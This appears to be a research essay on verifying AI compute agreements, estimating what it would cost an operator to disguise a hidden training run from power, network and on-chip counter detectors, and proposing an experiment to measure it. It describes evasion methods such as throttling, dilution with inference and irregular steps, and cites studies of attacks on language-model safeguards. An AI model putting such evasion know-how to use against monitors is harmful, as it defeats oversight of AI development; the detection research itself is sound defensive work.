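Each channel catches some disguises and lets others through. Let C₁ be the cost of the cheapest disguise that gets past the power detector, and let C₂ and C₃ be the same for network traffic and on-chip counters. A disguise may combine several changes to the workload. To stay hidden, the operator needs one that gets past all three detectors. Any such disguise gets past the power detector, so it costs at least C₁, and by the same argument at least C₂ and C₃:

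C(all) ≥ the largest of C₁, C₂ and C₃

Nothing in this argument limits C(all) from above. If no disguise gets past all three detectors, the operator can't hide at any price.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the extra training time that the cheapest successful disguise would require.

| Invented case | Power alone | Network alone | Counters alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
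| One disguise passes every channel | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Each channel needs its own disguise, and the costs add | 40% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| The disguises interfere with one another | 40% | 20% | 30% | 250% |

The slowdown from disguising each channel alone is the same in every row, so researchers who test one channel at a time can't tell which row describes real chips. Rahman and Tajdari's claim fits the middle row. Even in that row, the slowdowns might compound. If each disguise slows a run that the others have already slowed, the run takes 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.18 times as long, or 118 per cent longer.

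Real disguises could produce any of these cases. Training for only a tenth of each hour weakens the evidence in every channel, as in the top row. A battery hides the rhythm from a facility meter but doesn't change the counters' readings, so the operator would also need a disguise against the counters. Other disguises conflict with each other. Filler computation flattens the power signal by keeping the chip busy, but low-utilisation training, which the counters often miss, depends on the chip looking idle.

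Kimpson and colleagues met a similar problem within one channel. They give an upper limit on the hidden work that an energy check would miss, but it is exact only if a single schedule can minimize the energy used by the declared work, the energy used by the hidden work and the overhead at the same time.

The lower limit on C(all) also assumes that the verifier keeps each detector's threshold the same when adding channels. If the verifier instead adjusts the thresholds to keep the total false-alarm rate unchanged, each detector lets more disguises through and can be evaded with less overhead. For example, if the overhead needed to evade the power detector fell from 40 to 35 per cent, and one disguise passed every channel at 35 per cent, adding two channels would have reduced the overhead of hiding.

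### Combining the published prices

Researchers have published prices for getting past two sensors, and both sensors measure power. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much training speed their disguises against the current probe cost. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra computation a model needs when irregular training steps hide its rhythm from a facility meter. If an operator had to pay both prices in full, the run would take

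(1 + extra computation) ÷ (1 − share of speed lost)

times as long. With 93 per cent more computation and a 28 to 69 per cent loss of speed, the factor is 2.7 to 6.3. Nobody has measured whether the two costs multiply in this way.

| Disguise against the current probe | Missed by the hardened detector | Time factor alone | Time factor with irregular steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 0% | 1.4–2.3 | 2.7–4.4 |
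| Throttling | 0% | 1.6–1.7 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Dilution with inference | 0–1% | 1.9–2.3 | 3.7–4.4 |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 12–52% | 1.5–3.3 | 2.9–6.3 |

The lowest factor, 2.7, is for a disguise that the hardened detector caught every time. Only diluted low-rank adaptation often evaded that detector, and it rarely did once the rule for finding the optimiser update was in place. The factors therefore mainly describe disguises that failed, and the factor for one that worked could be higher or lower.

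There are several reasons to expect a lower factor. Diluting training with inference already interrupts the steps, so an operator might need less added irregularity to hide training from the facility meter. Using the 81 per cent measured after retuning lowers the range to between 2.5 and 5.9. The operator could also replace the irregular steps with energy storage, which would lower the time factor to between 1.4 and 3.3, unless the verifier had a meter on the chips' side of the storage.

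The two figures also come from different kinds of training. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, while low-rank adaptation changes an existing model. They note that an operator could combine disguises, but they tested each one separately. Neither figure includes the overhead of hiding from a network tap or the on-chip counters.

For the counters, the amount of padding roughly indicates how much a disguise costs. Rahman and Tajdari tried disguises that left the chip idle for up to 95 per cent of the time, which makes a job take 20 times as long at that upper limit. Their retrained detector still caught at least 98 per cent of that group of disguises in the held-out test. They conclude that hiding through dilution and idle time is not economically viable for runs as large as those behind the most capable models. That is reasonable for the most heavily padded disguises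 they tried, but it doesn't rule out a cheaper disguise of another kind.

### Who would pay

A slowdown by a factor of 2.7 to 6.3 would stretch a frontier run planned for 100 days to between 268 and 629 days. To finish on time, an operator with 100,000 chips would need another 170,000 to 530,000. At the $30,000 per chip implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate, the extra chips would cost about $5 billion to $16 billion. The operator would also have to hide the purchase and coordinate a much larger cluster.

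A slower run also gives the verifier more time to detect it. Suppose the verifier has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of detecting the run each day. It would catch a 100-day run 39 per cent of the time, a 268-day run 74 per cent of the time, and a 629-day run 96 per cent of the time. The extra time doesn't help if the same disguise works every day, as it did for some irregular runs in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations.

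The slowdown is much easier to tolerate for small runs. A five-day job would take 13 to 31 days at the same slowdown factors, and it might not need to be slowed that much. Taps between servers would miss a job that fits inside one server, and the job would barely change a facility meter's reading. Kimpson and colleagues found that training on a single A100 processor changed its 370-watt draw by only a few watts in each cycle, because one chip has no gradient exchange to wait for. The slowdown needed to hide such a job therefore depends only on the sensors on or beside the chip.

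Whether that matters depends on the agreement. If it restricts only the largest runs, a hidden five-day job may be within the rules. If it also forbids adapting existing models in certain ways, the verifier can't rely on cost to prevent violations.

Cost also deters a company more than a state. A company has to recover its spending, while a state that wants a military advantage may accept a sixfold increase, and may also be able to wait. If better chips and methods halved the computation needed for a given model every year, a state that started 1.4 years later could disguise a run at 2.7 times the normal cost and pay no more than an undisguised run costs today. At 6.3 times the normal cost, the wait would be 2.7 years. Making disguises expensive would therefore mainly delay such a state, which helps only if other governments use the time, for example to inspect the site or follow up a whistleblower's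 report.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could measure C(all) directly. For each set of channels, an evader would look for the cheapest disguise that kept the detection rate below an agreed level. Three channels would require seven searches, one for each channel alone, one for each pair, and one for all three together. The results would replace the invented numbers with measured ones and show how much each channel contributes.

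To measure what a channel contributes, researchers need to remove it and have the evader search for a new disguise. Rerunning the detector on the old disguises without that channel's readings isn't enough, because a disguise built to pass three channels may include resource-intensive changes that two channels don't require.

The experiment needs many connected processors, recorded by all the sensors at once. Tests with disguised training have used at most eight, all in one machine. Two machines would be enough to send gradients across a cable that a tap could monitor, but a test that small could understate how well the power meter would work in a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues expect the training rhythm in the power signal to grow in proportion to the number of chips, while the rhythms of the chips' own power controllers grow only as its square root. With 64 chips, the training rhythm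 would therefore be eight times as strong relative to the controllers' rhythms as it is on one chip.

The recordings also need a common clock. Rahman and Tajdari aligned their wall plug's readings with the chip's to within half a second, which is about half a cycle of a typical large training run. With an error that large, a burst of traffic during a dip in power could look the same as one during a peak. A detector then couldn't use the relation between the two signals, which may be the most valuable thing fusion adds.

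Kimpson and colleagues accept that claims about what reaches an external meter are only predictions until someone records the meter and the chips at the same time. They plan to replace their simulations with measurements from many processors, but don't yet have the hardware.

The permitted work should be at least as varied as the disguises and include services with changing demand, servers that only process prompts, and large batches of offline inference. Kimpson and colleagues warn that the last two can produce a rhythm like that of training. Some of the permitted work should also run behind batteries or with power smoothing on, so that the detector can't treat a flat signal as proof of cheating.

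In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson recommends testing detectors on unfamiliar disguises and on permitted workloads they weren't trained on. He used separate days to develop the detector, set its threshold and run the final test. But he had already measured detection of hidden training on the development recordings, so only the false-alarm rates and continuous monitoring results came from fresh data. A larger experiment could avoid this problem by having a separate team prepare some of the disguises and permitted workloads after the detectors are final.

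Testers should then compare every combination of channels with the strongest single-channel detector at the same total false-alarm rate. For the current probe, that detector should include the rule for finding optimiser updates. The comparison would show whether the stricter thresholds needed for several channels cancel out the benefit of combining them.

A week of recording gives about 2,000 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce around 20 false alarms. Much lower rates are harder to check. To test a rate of 0.1 per cent per day, Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 days without the large hidden run and got three alarms. Recording that many real days on one cluster would take five and a half years, so researchers would probably have to estimate such low rates with simulations fitted to real recordings.

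### Reporting the price

Irregular steps slow the learning without slowing the chips, so speed alone is a poor measure of how much extra computation a disguise requires. Kimpson and colleagues therefore trained a model with the disguise on 400 million tokens, recorded its loss (a measure of its prediction errors), and worked out how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. Dividing 400 million by that number gives the factor by which the disguise increases the computation.

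Researchers need to tune the training settings for both the ordinary run and the disguised one, because tuning only the ordinary run will overstate the extra computation the disguise needs. When Kimpson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate according to the size of each step, for example, the disguise needed 116 per cent more computation, compared with 81 per cent under the best settings they found. They repeated the main comparisons three times, which left an uncertainty of five or six percentage points.

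The experiment should combine this measure with the loss of speed, and list money spent on batteries and other equipment separately. It should also give two estimates of the overhead from dilution, one that treats the added inference as waste and one that assumes customers wanted it.

### How hard the evader should try

The main risk in such an experiment is that the evader stops searching too early. A search can find a disguise that works, but it can't prove that none with lower overhead exists, so its result is an upper limit on C(all). Finding a low-overhead disguise is enough to show that the tested detectors can be evaded with little overhead on the tested hardware. If the evader finds only high-overhead disguises, a better search might still find one with less.

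*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests protections for language models, assumes that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. It aims to find out whether a defence can be broken, rather than how hard it is to break. To make the search for a disguise credible, an experiment on hidden training should give the evader the same advantages, because a state can run a long search. But the experiment has to count the computation used by the disguised run itself, because the verifier hopes that the amount required will deter cheating.

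Researchers also use the word "adaptive" for attackers of very different strength. The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of protections for AI systems that retrieve documents, knew only one fact about the defence. *TriShieldRAG* describes this attacker as "adaptive but minimal" and notes that much stronger ones exist. Researchers testing training detectors should therefore report what the evader knew, how many disguises it tried and whether it could see the detectors' scores. The strongest evader would know every detector and how the verifier combines their results, and would optimise against all of them together, as He and colleagues did with image classifiers.

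One search method may find only disguises with a high overhead when another would find one with less. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards on a language model with two types of attack. The best safeguard let through only 3 per cent of attacks of one type but 19 per cent of the other, even though the second type used a thirtieth of the search effort.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also explain why separate tests can't replace a test of the whole system. An attacker may be able to defeat each of two safeguards with a different input, but have no single input that defeats both. Safeguards can also affect one another when they run in sequence. In the test, the full set was expected to wrongly refuse 60 per cent of harmless requests, based on the safeguards' separate error rates, but it refused 83 per cent. Sensors on a chip usually don't alter one another's readings, so this problem should be smaller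 for a verifier. A verifier should still measure the false alarms of the complete monitor, because permitted work may trigger its detectors together or separately.

As a control, they also ran the same attack twice against the model without safeguards. The two runs largely succeeded on the same tasks because some tasks were easier for the attacker. Similarly, two sensors may both miss a disguised job because it contains very little training, rather than because they share a weakness. Repeating the search against each detector, and comparing jobs with the same amount of training, would help separate the two explanations.

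*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turns such lessons into a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences, but warns that completing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test, and that following it blindly would probably do harm. It also reports that researchers re-testing a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Publishing working detectors and synchronised recordings would let other teams spend that time looking for disguises that need fewer resources.

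The seven searches would occupy the cluster for only about 24 days if each tried 1,000 disguises for five minutes apiece. Confirming how much the best disguises hinder training would take longer, because each test run would have to train a model far enough to compare its loss with that of ordinary training.

### The equipment so far

Rahman has planned a rig that would cover part of this experiment. It is meant to test what can be learned from the physical signals if an operator forges the on-chip readings. The project's page on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, lists six RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. A current probe, magnetic and temperature sensors, a thermal camera and microphones, including one for ultrasound, would surround the cards. The parts cost about $13,000, including roughly $1,300 for the sensors and their recording electronics.

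The list does not include a network tap. Several of the sensors also measure effects of the current a chip draws, which produces both its heat and much of its magnetic field. The sensors would make forged readings harder to sustain, but a disguise that changes the chip's power draw could affect many of them together. Six consumer cards are a limited substitute for a cluster of data-centre processors.

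Another setup shows that recording power and on-chip readings together is practical on a small scale. *Gabriel Kulp*, a mentor page from the MATS research fellowship programme, describes a data-centre processor with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers can read these sensors and the processor's own counters from the same program that runs training and inference. The setup has only one processor, and Kulp's project uses it to study how information leaks from AI models rather than to detect disguised training.

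No results from Rahman's rig appear to be public yet. No published study seems to combine power, network and on-chip signals against an operator trying to hide training. Adding a second machine to either setup, and tapping the cable between the two machines, would let researchers record all three channels during the same disguised run.
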